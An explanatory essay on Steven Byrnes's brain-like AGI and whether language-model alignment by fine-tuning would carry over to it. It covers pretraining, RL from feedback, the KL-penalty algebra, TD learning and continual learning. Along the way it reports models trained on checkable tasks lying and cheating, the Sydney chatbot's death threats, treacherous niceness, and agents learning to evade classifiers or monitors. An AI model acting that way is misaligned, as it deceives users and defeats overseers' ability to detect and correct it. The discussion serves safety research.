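# Brain-like AGI without separate pretraining and post-training: what happens to alignment by fine-tuning

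## How language models are trained in stages, and how a brain-like AGI would learn

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, on an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, is the largest and makes the model capable. Most alignment work happens in post-training, which covers everything between pretraining and release, when developers adjust the model until it behaves acceptably. The main tool of post-training is fine-tuning, i.e. further training of a model that already works.

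Some researchers expect the most powerful future systems to be developed differently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical version that would learn and plan by the same principles as the human brain. It would start out useless, become competent by predicting and acting, and keep learning for as long as it ran. Its developers would never have a finished network to adjust. How much of alignment by fine-tuning could carry over to brain-like AGI therefore depends on how each kind of system learns.

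### The stages of a language model

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. The first stage, pretraining, is self-supervised learning, meaning that the correct answers come from the data itself, because each document already contains the next token. For each token, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

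A language model acquires nearly all its abilities in pretraining, including grammar, facts, programming and the styles of many kinds of writers. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has done most of the detailed thinking about brain-like AGI, points out in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that pretraining turns text the network observes directly into text it outputs. This is imitative learning in a strict sense, and it doesn't depend on any desire to imitate.

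Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Developers train the model on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want, typically a request followed by a good reply. This teaches the model to answer a request rather than continue the text. Before fine-tuning, many developers add a stage called midtraining, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes as a way to make the shift from general text to post-training data less abrupt.

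The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a signal of how well it did, without an example answer to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several replies to a request and people say which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and training then makes replies that score well more likely. If another AI model does the comparing, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. This stage changes the model's tone, helpfulness and willingness to refuse, and it usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before.

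A further round of reinforcement learning uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. It mainly improves long chains of reasoning and multi-step work. Byrnes says this round uses a lot of computing power, mostly to generate attempts, and makes relatively few updates to the weights. It also differs from training on human feedback because the program rewards whatever passes its check. Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

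The sequence developed gradually. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) dates the transformer, the network design behind these models, to 2017, human feedback and chatbots to 2022, and extended reasoning before an answer to 2024. The sequence can also be used outside text. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) applied pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference-based reinforcement learning to an agent that plays *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat video game, from the images on the screen. But the sequence does need a large stock of recorded behaviour to imitate at the start.

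Then the developer releases the model, and the weights stop changing. What a user explains in a conversation stays in the context window, the text that the network can take in at once, and in the temporary activations it produces. A new conversation starts without any of it, unless the system has saved notes.

Training a neural network on a new task has long tended to wreck its performance on old ones, a problem called catastrophic interference, so it is not obvious that training in stages should work. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* attributes most of the reduction in this problem to scale and pretraining. Wider networks show less interference between tasks, and pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from scratch. If a few weeks of training on conduct erased what a model had learned about chemistry, no company could align its models this way. Because forgetting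 is limited, the parts of post-training aimed at values and conduct can form an alignment pass, a bounded period of training after which the developer tests the model and ships it.

### Byrnes's picture of a brain-like AGI

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an AI that gets its abilities from the same algorithmic tricks as the brain. It would not be a copy of anyone's brain, and it need not have human drives. He classifies it as a form of model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning that has not been invented yet. He thinks that, for safety purposes, it is more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games and Atari games, than like a language model.

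The long name describes the parts. The *model* is a world model, which predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions. The *actor* proposes thoughts and plans. The *critic* is the value function, a learned estimate of future reward that lets the agent judge a plan before carrying it out. Byrnes calls a thought's positive or negative score its valence. The reward function supplies the ground truth about how well things are going.

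In rough outline, planning starts with a thought, such as going to the gym. The world model fills in what going would involve, and the value function assigns the thought a valence. The reward circuitry may use this guess or override it based on its own inputs, such as pain or a sweet taste. If the final valence is good, the plan stays active and starts to control the muscles. If it is bad, another thought replaces it, perhaps going to the café.

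All of this except the reward function learns from scratch. Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) uses the phrase for a system whose outputs are at first random and no more useful than chance, and become useful only through learning within one lifetime. A network with random weights and an empty flash drive both fit this definition. Such a system still begins with a learning algorithm, a wiring plan and settings such as learning rates, so it is not a blank slate. What it learns also need not come from its surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but doesn't specify how to sing one. The bird could learn to sing it by trial and error, and the song would still count as innate.

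Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth. As evidence, he points to the fairly uniform structure of the cortex, which one general learning algorithm would explain, and to newborns. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. Others think that evolution in effect pretrains the cortex.

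This division of labour explains how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human's rewards high social status. The hardwired Steering Subsystem needs its own senses because the genome cannot specify which cortical neurons will come to represent a hawk. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The genome also cannot specify which neurons will come to represent learned concepts such as debt or popularity, so the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to them.

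In an artificial version, programmers would write the steering part. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, where they can put whatever they want. Some ingredients are probably necessary for intelligence, such as a drive towards curiosity early in training. Social instincts seem unnecessary, since high-functioning sociopaths lack some of them and still understand the world well. *Two subsystems* therefore predicts that developers will leave such instincts out by default, and may add drives no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance.

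An essay in *Asterisk*, sympathetic to Byrnes, calls his theory of the brain "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits a steering part with many specific rules and a learning part built on a generic plan, though it could also fit other theories. The anatomy matters less for alignment than it may seem, because engineers could build an agent with this structure even if Byrnes turned out to be wrong about the striatum.

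### How the value function learns

The value function begins as noise like everything else that learns from scratch. The standard way to train it from reward is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which compares each guess with the guess made one step later. After every step the agent makes this update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the agent's situation before the step and s′ its situation after. V(s) is the current estimate of future reward from s, and r is the reward received during the step. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts compared with immediate reward. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves. The arrow means the value on the right replaces the one on the left. The bracketed term is the TD error, the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before the step.

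Byrnes's *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised 2024) gives the example of someone downstairs who feels cold, thinks of a cosy sweater and goes up to fetch it. Suppose that being on the stairs has a value of 2, standing at the open drawer has a value of 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The step from the stairs to the drawer brings no reward, so r is 0. The term in brackets is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and the value of being on the stairs rises from 2 to 2 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.25. This value rises before any reward arrives, only because the stairs led to a state that already had value. With enough repetitions, value spreads back from the warmth of the sweater to whatever reliably comes before it.

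Some dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that closely parallels this error term, which is one reason to think that brains do something similar. Byrnes's account differs from the textbook method in two ways. In the standard method, value estimates the sum of all future rewards, but he suspects that the brain's version is closer to a prediction of the next ground-truth signal, whenever it arrives. For example, a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He says this difference matters little overall. The second difference matters more for alignment. Value does not have to spread backward through each step of the trip to get the sweater. The idea of fetching it stays in mind throughout, so the learning algorithm can attach the valence directly to that idea. As a result, what such an agent wants is defined by the concepts it has learned.

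Watching people improves a brain-like AGI's predictions but does not directly give it new wants. If it sees a man queue and come away with ice cream, it learns what queuing leads to, but whether it joins the queue depends on whether its value function already favours ice cream. A language model in pretraining has no such gap between what it observes and what it does. In Byrnes's account, a brain-like AGI's wants depend entirely on reward. He gives the example of MuZero, which would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero.

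### No line between training and deployment

Continual learning is the lasting updating of a system while it is in use. Byrnes illustrates it with an example from economics, in which an AI encounters two conflicting expectations. Demand curves usually slope down, so employers should buy less labour when its price rises, yet many studies find that minimum wages do not cause unemployment. The AI works out a more refined view that accommodates both, and builds on that view from then on.

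If a language model encounters the conflict during training, gradient updates change its weights, and any reconciled view it forms is present in every later conversation. If a user raises the conflict after release, the model may reason its way to the same view, but its weights don't change, so the view exists only in its activations and the text of that conversation. A brain-like learner uses the same process in both cases, updating its world model whenever it encounters the conflict, before or after release.

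Byrnes considers this an advantage of brain-like designs, because their builders would have to solve the central problem of intelligence once instead of twice. The contrast is not quite that sharp, since brains also hold some things briefly in working memory and store others in lasting changes to synapses. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* acknowledges this, but adds that natural learning systems overlap across timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, without the hard boundary that a language model has between context and weights. That boundary matters for alignment because it gives a developer a point at which to say that training is over.

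Companies could still release brain-like AGIs much as they release products now, for economic reasons. Training one to competence would be expensive and copying it cheap, so a company would presumably train one system, save a snapshot (a copy of its state at one moment) and deploy a thousand copies. To a customer, this would look much like a product launch, but each copy would keep learning on the job, and copies in different jobs would become increasingly different. The company's tests of the snapshot would not cover what the copies learned later. Byrnes doubts that developers could switch off this learning and still have an AGI. He compares a person without continual learning to a patient with severe amnesia, who cannot remember a name for a minute.

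### Whether anyone will build one

No brain-like AGI exists, but Byrnes expects one to overtake language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that superintelligence of this type is probably 5 to 25 years away. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance instead see language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. The *Asterisk* essay reports that many AI researchers think continual learning and a built-in world model are unnecessary, because a large enough language model might already store what it needs. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even under a new paradigm, AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, so it may be fairly similar to today's chatbots.

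Language models have meanwhile improved quickly. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists new models from November 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and thinks that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. A week later, he reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

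This is awkward for Byrnes's argument. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argued that a better kind of AI could exist even though nobody had found it, just as the Riemann hypothesis might have a simple proof even though a million-dollar prize had not produced one. The analogy still holds, but he also expected language models to be no more than a helpful research tool in the search for a new paradigm, much like earlier software. That is harder to maintain about a system that has done this. In *My AGI safety research*, on 4 December 2026, he repeated his view that the learning algorithm of the cortex is different from language models and more powerful.

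His reason is that a model can learn only so much while its weights are frozen. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) and the discussion below it rely on a thought experiment in which developers strip every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, then place textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The network produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and he thinks there are too many such steps to fit into one pass. A human student can work through them over weeks because her brain changes as she reads.

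One critic in the discussion replied that a model can write explanations suited to itself, and that stored activations from those notes can substitute for updated weights. Byrnes regards the notes as more textbook material, which the model must again read without prior understanding on the next pass. The critic conceded that current models would fail the test, but thought further scaling might change that, and added that automating AI research may not require learning such a deep field from scratch. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes also cited mathematicians' impression that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames, but that impression predates the autumn's run of proofs and needs rechecking.

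Language models may also start to learn continually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the problem may be "not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If they do, even people who don't share Byrnes's forecast would have reason to worry about the loss of a fixed model. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk on widely deployed agents that keep learning, warns that many existing alignment and evaluation techniques, including post-training by reinforcement learning, assume a single static base model.

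## The case that fine-tuning only selects among behaviours the model already has

Continual learning would remove the fixed model that alignment by fine-tuning starts from. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would also lack something more basic, which is a set of existing behaviours to select from. In his account, fine-tuning makes a language model behave well by favouring some of the behaviours it learned in pretraining, whereas a brain-like AGI's behaviour would have to be built by reward.

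### Where a language model's behaviour comes from

Random outputs almost never add up to a working program or a sound business plan, so when an AI produces one, its success needs an explanation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation of skilled people, as in pretraining. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. He attributes nearly all of a current language model's competence to imitation, and nearly all of a brain-like AGI's to consequentialism.

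People imitate each other too, but Byrnes thinks they do it by a different mechanism. The brain predicts sounds when listening to speech, but to speak it has to send commands to the larynx, and no simple rule turns the predictions into the commands. People also copy others only when they want to, unlike a language model in pretraining. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example that you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

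Pretraining copies people's habits and aims along with their skills. Byrnes notes that a base model may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. Once developers connect the model to tools, the same expectation can produce an action instead of just text, and that action still reflects what people do when they are cold. Copying people doesn't guarantee good conduct. Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, nicknamed Sydney, made death threats. According to Byrnes, its training consisted of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, and its misbehaviour had "a very human flavor of craziness".

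*Foom & Doom 2* sorts a base model's behaviour into three kinds: sincere niceness, which persists when circumstances change; treacherous niceness, which would turn into betrayal given the chance; and a good deal of incoherent or grumpy output. Sincere niceness is far more common than the treacherous kind, because people who write kindly on the internet are usually not plotting anything. Training on human feedback then removes most of the incoherent and grumpy output. Both kinds of niceness produce the same replies, so the training leaves the ratio between them about where pretraining set it. If Byrnes is right, a chatbot's good character comes more from its pretraining text than from human feedback.

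A brain-like AGI could read the same text without becoming kinder, because observing people does not directly give it new wants. Byrnes allows one exception, a reward function that makes kindness feel good in itself, but he says nobody knows how to write one.

### Counting the bits in a hard proof

Byrnes illustrates the claim with figures that he describes as somewhat made up. He guesses that a model asked for a difficult mathematical proof would answer correctly with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ at random initialisation and 0.1% after pretraining. Feedback from people or another AI would raise this to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would raise it to 30%. The stages can be compared by measuring each rise in bits. One bit is one doubling of the probability, so a stage that raises it from p to q contributes log₂(q/p) bits.

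| Stage | Probability before | Probability after | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Training on feedback | 0.1% | 1% | 3.3 |
| Training on checkable tasks | 1% | 30% | 4.9 |

In Byrnes's example, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%, though his shorthand for the share is 99%. His later essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) gives another invented example, in which imitation supplies 322 bits and reinforcement learning supplies 10.

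Measured in percentage points, reinforcement learning looks far more important than pretraining, because it adds 29 points to the success rate and pretraining adds only 0.1. Those 29 points matter to anyone who wants a proof, and Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning makes a huge practical difference. The bits, by contrast, measure how far the search through possible outputs had narrowed before reinforcement learning began.

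This measure depends too heavily on the length of the answer. A network choosing at random among 100,000 tokens has a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing any particular ten-token string. A proof of hundreds of tokens would start from a far lower probability, and most of the bits from pretraining would go towards writing grammatical mathematics of any kind. Almost any skill that a model expresses in long text will therefore appear to come from pretraining, even if reinforcement learning contributed a lot to the reasoning.

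A commenter on the later essay argued that pretraining fills a model with facts that have nothing to do with alignment, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while goals and dispositions might take very few bits to specify and matter far more. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals as well, citing the coat example. The commenter answered that you couldn't determine from any share of the bits whether a model had become ruthless, and Byrnes called this a very reasonable stance. So the calculation supports his account of where competence comes from but is weak evidence about values. His case about values rests on the ratio of sincere to treacherous niceness, which nobody has measured.

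### Why a penalty for drifting helps a language model and would stop a from-scratch learner

The penalty for drifting that developers often use in feedback training compares the model with a fixed earlier copy, called the reference model. The algebra of this penalty puts the selection argument in exact form. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to a reply y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise

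J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible replies. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving apart. To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the first equation makes π_ref cancel, and what remains is

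J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π*(y)]

β ln Z does not depend on π. The sum is also a KL divergence, between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore largest when π equals π*. The probability of each reply under this best policy is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

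Suppose the desired behaviour earns a reward r and all other behaviour earns zero. Training then multiplies the odds of the desired behaviour by exp(r/β). If r/β is 3, the factor is about 20. A behaviour that the reference model shows 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4, which become about 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. A behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ rises only to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹, so in practice the model still never shows it.

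Raising that behaviour's probability to 50% would take a factor of 10⁵⁰, so r/β would have to be 50 × ln 10, or about 115. A penalty that weak would restrain almost nothing, because a reply that scored a tenth of r higher than its rivals would become about 100,000 times more likely relative to them. Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so the model would need 10⁵⁰ attempts on average before the behaviour was first rewarded.

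For a language model, the penalty is useful because it keeps the model close to the competence it already has. The reward model was trained only on ordinary replies, so it is unreliable on strange text. If developers optimise hard against it without the penalty, they get meaningless replies that score well. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines a model that just prints "bean bean bean". The reference model gives such strings a tiny probability, so the penalty on them outweighs their reward.

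A from-scratch learner begins by acting at random. If its developers used the untrained network as the reference model, the penalty for departing from it would keep the agent's behaviour close to random, and Byrnes says it would never do anything "beyond writhing around". For the agent to become competent, they would have to let reward move it far from that starting point, and the penalty would then not stop a badly chosen reward from teaching it bad behaviour. They could instead take a later snapshot, once the agent was competent, and use that as the reference, but by then reward would already have formed the desires that the penalty preserved.

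In the same essay, an imagined critic points out that over-optimised language models become useless rather than dangerous, and asks why a brain-like AGI would be any different. Byrnes answers that today's reinforcement learning works badly outside a few settings such as board games, while brains use reinforcement learning to carry out long plans that succeed the first time, like a moon landing. He expects an algorithm as strong as the brain's, given a carelessly designed reward, to produce an agent that competently pursues something strange.

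### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws them out

The main objection to this view is that it describes an earlier generation of language models. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* identifies 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining, followed by a shift to large amounts of reinforcement learning. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called training on checkable tasks the "de facto new major stage" of 2025. In 2016 Yann LeCun compared AI training to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* suggests that, with agents, reinforcement learning may now use a larger share of computing power than that comparison implies.

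If this continues, language models and brain-like AGI may differ only in degree, and alignment methods might carry over. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took roughly this view in the discussion below *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks that developers could move gradually from language models to systems like MuZero, probably by using a language model as one component, and that feedback training and interpretability would transfer.

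Byrnes doesn't dispute the growth. In the later essay he repeats a guess that reinforcement learning takes 20% of training compute and allows that it could be more than half. But in pretraining a model gets a correct answer to learn from at every token, while in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks it gets one pass or fail after a long attempt. He estimates that if reinforcement learning took half the compute, it might still supply only 0.01% of the information. A commenter asked why companies would spend so much on something so inefficient. Byrnes replied that it makes a small change to the model that companies badly want, and that the only cheaper way to get it is to copy a model that already has it.

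Reinforcement learning might give a model new abilities, or it might make existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

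In one of their own training runs, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. They had left out the KL penalty, so it couldn't have caused the fall. The most plausible cause is that a model learns only from answers it happens to produce. Adding a small KL penalty reduced the share further. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, widened the range of problems it could solve.

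With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, and found that the trained models were ahead at every number of attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns about accidental successes on tasks with few possible answers. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

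A newer study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), supports them. It examined 29 problems that a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. Without reinforcement learning, the model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did add some reasoning ability, but formatting accounted for much more of the improvement.

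Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can do more than select existing behaviours. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model almost never solved the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably solved them within 16. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and to build new kinds of expression. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does this by perfecting simple steps until the model can chain many of them together.

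Byrnes offers an explanation that fits both sets of results, in reply to a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues that reported solutions entirely absent from the base model. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will solve the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely for any practical test to detect. If fine-tuning raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. The ability looks new, even though the base model could already get each step right some of the time.

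This argument is persuasive about the individual steps, but it fits poorly with Byrnes's estimates in bits. Going from 10⁻²⁰ to 36% is a gain of 65 bits, far more than the 8 or 10 in his invented examples. Byrnes notes that a longer solution also starts from a much lower probability at random initialisation, so pretraining still contributes the larger share of the bits. That is true, but it is also an effect of the solution's length. Whether a reliable chain of familiar steps counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

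For brain-like AGI, it matters more whether reinforcement learning can work without steps the model already knows, and the evidence mostly favours Byrnes. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of small algebra problems. Models that had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning learned to handle three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Models that could solve each part but had never seen a chain didn't improve at all. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining. This sometimes widened what they could do, but they generally gained most where they already succeeded more often over repeated attempts.

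Chess allows a closer look because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also strengthened wrong moves, as well as correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%. Ordinary sampling can still easily produce a move with a probability below 5%. Models with better pretraining ended up stronger, and starting reinforcement learning too early brought limited gains. But the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for one of the smaller models.

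Chess is also the clearest case of reinforcement learning without any human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play and, as Byrnes points out, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. Shen and colleagues explain that nobody trains language models this way because there are so many possible outputs that a random network would almost never earn a reward. A brain-like AGI would need an algorithm that overcomes this problem. With one, it would acquire its skills much as AlphaZero did.

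All of these experiments used small open models or artificial tasks. The systems proving famous conjectures in 2026 are far larger and trained with much more reinforcement learning, and their developers don't publish comparisons like these. Byrnes thinks the conclusion still holds for them. He points out that mathematicians could follow the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, using concepts they already had. He adds that the models' written reasoning is still mostly readable, whereas he would expect heavy reinforcement learning to turn it into gibberish, since reward usually depends only on the final answer. One critic replied that a mathematician's notes stay readable while her intuitions change completely, and that the same could be true of a model's reasoning. Byrnes granted that models may form some new abstractions behind readable text, but doubted that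 training could totally transform their abstractions without the text showing signs of it.

### What more reinforcement learning would mean for safety

Byrnes's forecast for brain-like AGI doesn't depend on language models staying as they are. If reinforcement learning comes to account for most of their competence, he expects them to become more dangerous, for the same reason he expects brain-like AGI to be dangerous. Training on checkable tasks rewards whatever succeeds, so he expects it to make more of a model's behaviour treacherous and less of it sincere. He compares this to an exchange rate between competence and niceness. Some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and fixing such bugs should reduce how much niceness is lost for a given gain in competence. He doesn't know whether that loss can ever be eliminated.

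*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* presents this as a dilemma. Byrnes thinks that if language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond human knowledge, and a different kind of AI will. If someone does get them to do that, he thinks the method will have to be consequentialist and will make them ruthless.

A commenter objected that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals while reinforcement learning made it more capable. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress like humanity's, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only choosing ideas by their results would keep working for that long. Over the centuries, the influence of pretraining would fade. The commenter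 pointed out that humans also judge ideas by results, and that social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. If imitation gives a model something like those instincts, the model might keep them as it learns.

The thought experiment concerns thousands of years, but the systems people worry about now have had months of reinforcement learning. Byrnes doesn't know how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes the niceness that comes from human text, but he considers it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount has already led to lying and cheating. If the dilution is slow, language models could become very capable while their alignment still depends largely on pretraining.

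A brain-like AGI would not start with any such niceness, so its reward function would have to supply all of it. The obvious way to borrow from language models is to train a classifier on examples of good and bad conduct and use its score as the reward, but Byrnes expects this to teach the agent to avoid getting caught.

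## What each language-model alignment method needs from a finished model

A classifier that scores conduct is one of the few parts of language-model alignment that developers could attach to a brain-like AGI almost unchanged, because all it has to do is supply a reward. Other methods ask more of the system in training. How much of each would survive depends on which of these four things it needs:

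- a human-like stock of behaviours, so that the system already acts well some of the time and training only has to make it do so more often
- a fixed reference model, i.e. an earlier copy against which training measures or limits change
- being the last change anyone makes, so that the system people use is the one the developer trained and tested
- a system that takes on values from text, so that training on descriptions or examples of good conduct improves its own conduct

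Some alignment methods need a fixed reference model, or need fine-tuning to be the last change to the model. Continual learning threatens both conditions in any system, including a language model. A language model's stock of behaviours and its tendency to take on values from text come from imitative pretraining. A language model that kept learning after release would therefore start out with both, but a brain-like AGI would not.

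### When alignment training is no longer the last change

AI researcher Stephanie Chan gave the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* at a 2025 conference on lifelong learning agents. Chan names three families of methods that assume a static base model: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Developers apply all three before deployment. Chan adds that this post-training is so large and expensive that "It cannot be done repeatedly!" In one of the talk's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. In another, half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

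The argument from cost is weaker than the argument from static models. No developer could rerun all of post-training on that many diverging models, but a developer might not need to. Some alignment datasets contain only a few million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions. If a short refresher worked, its cost would probably not rule it out.

Chan also looks for methods that don't assume a static model. Classifiers can check outputs while the system is in use, and probes that need little compute can read its internal activations, although Chan expects these to be insufficient on their own. A more ambitious idea draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web. Experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, while logic and fundamental values are near the centre and change last. An AI with this structure might learn new facts for years and keep its values. Chan leaves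 open how developers would get the right values into the centre.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), one of a series of posts on language-model agents, describes the problem as the loss of a last-mover advantage. At present, safety training and testing come last, and nothing afterwards changes the weights. Once a model learns on the job, the job becomes another stage of post-training, which rewards the model for doing what the customer wants. A developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating, but has much less control over what the model learns from a customer's work. The post points out that people paid by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and that people in sales often become better at manipulation. Continual learning can also undermine monitoring, because an agent that learns from a monitor's scores is in effect trained to escape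 detection.

How bad this is depends on how the agent learns. If it stores its lessons as text notes, the developer can read the notes, delete them and go back to the model that passed the tests. All of this is harder if the agent changes its own weights without limit. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the general public, partly because of the risks. A brain-like AGI would be an extreme case, since everything it learned would go into the same networks that hold the rest of its knowledge and desires.

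Later learning could also undo alignment without overwriting it. Samuel Knoche observes in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that developers train a model to refuse requests based on the concepts it has at the time. If its concept of deception or harm later changes, the model may see the same request differently and no longer refuse. Knoche raises this as a theoretical concern and reports no experiment on it, but it would apply more strongly to a system that rebuilt its concepts many times.

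### Preference fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a model that already produces human-like behaviours, because it can strengthen only what the model produces. It usually also needs a reference model for the KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same result without training a separate reward model, and it includes the reference model in its loss function.

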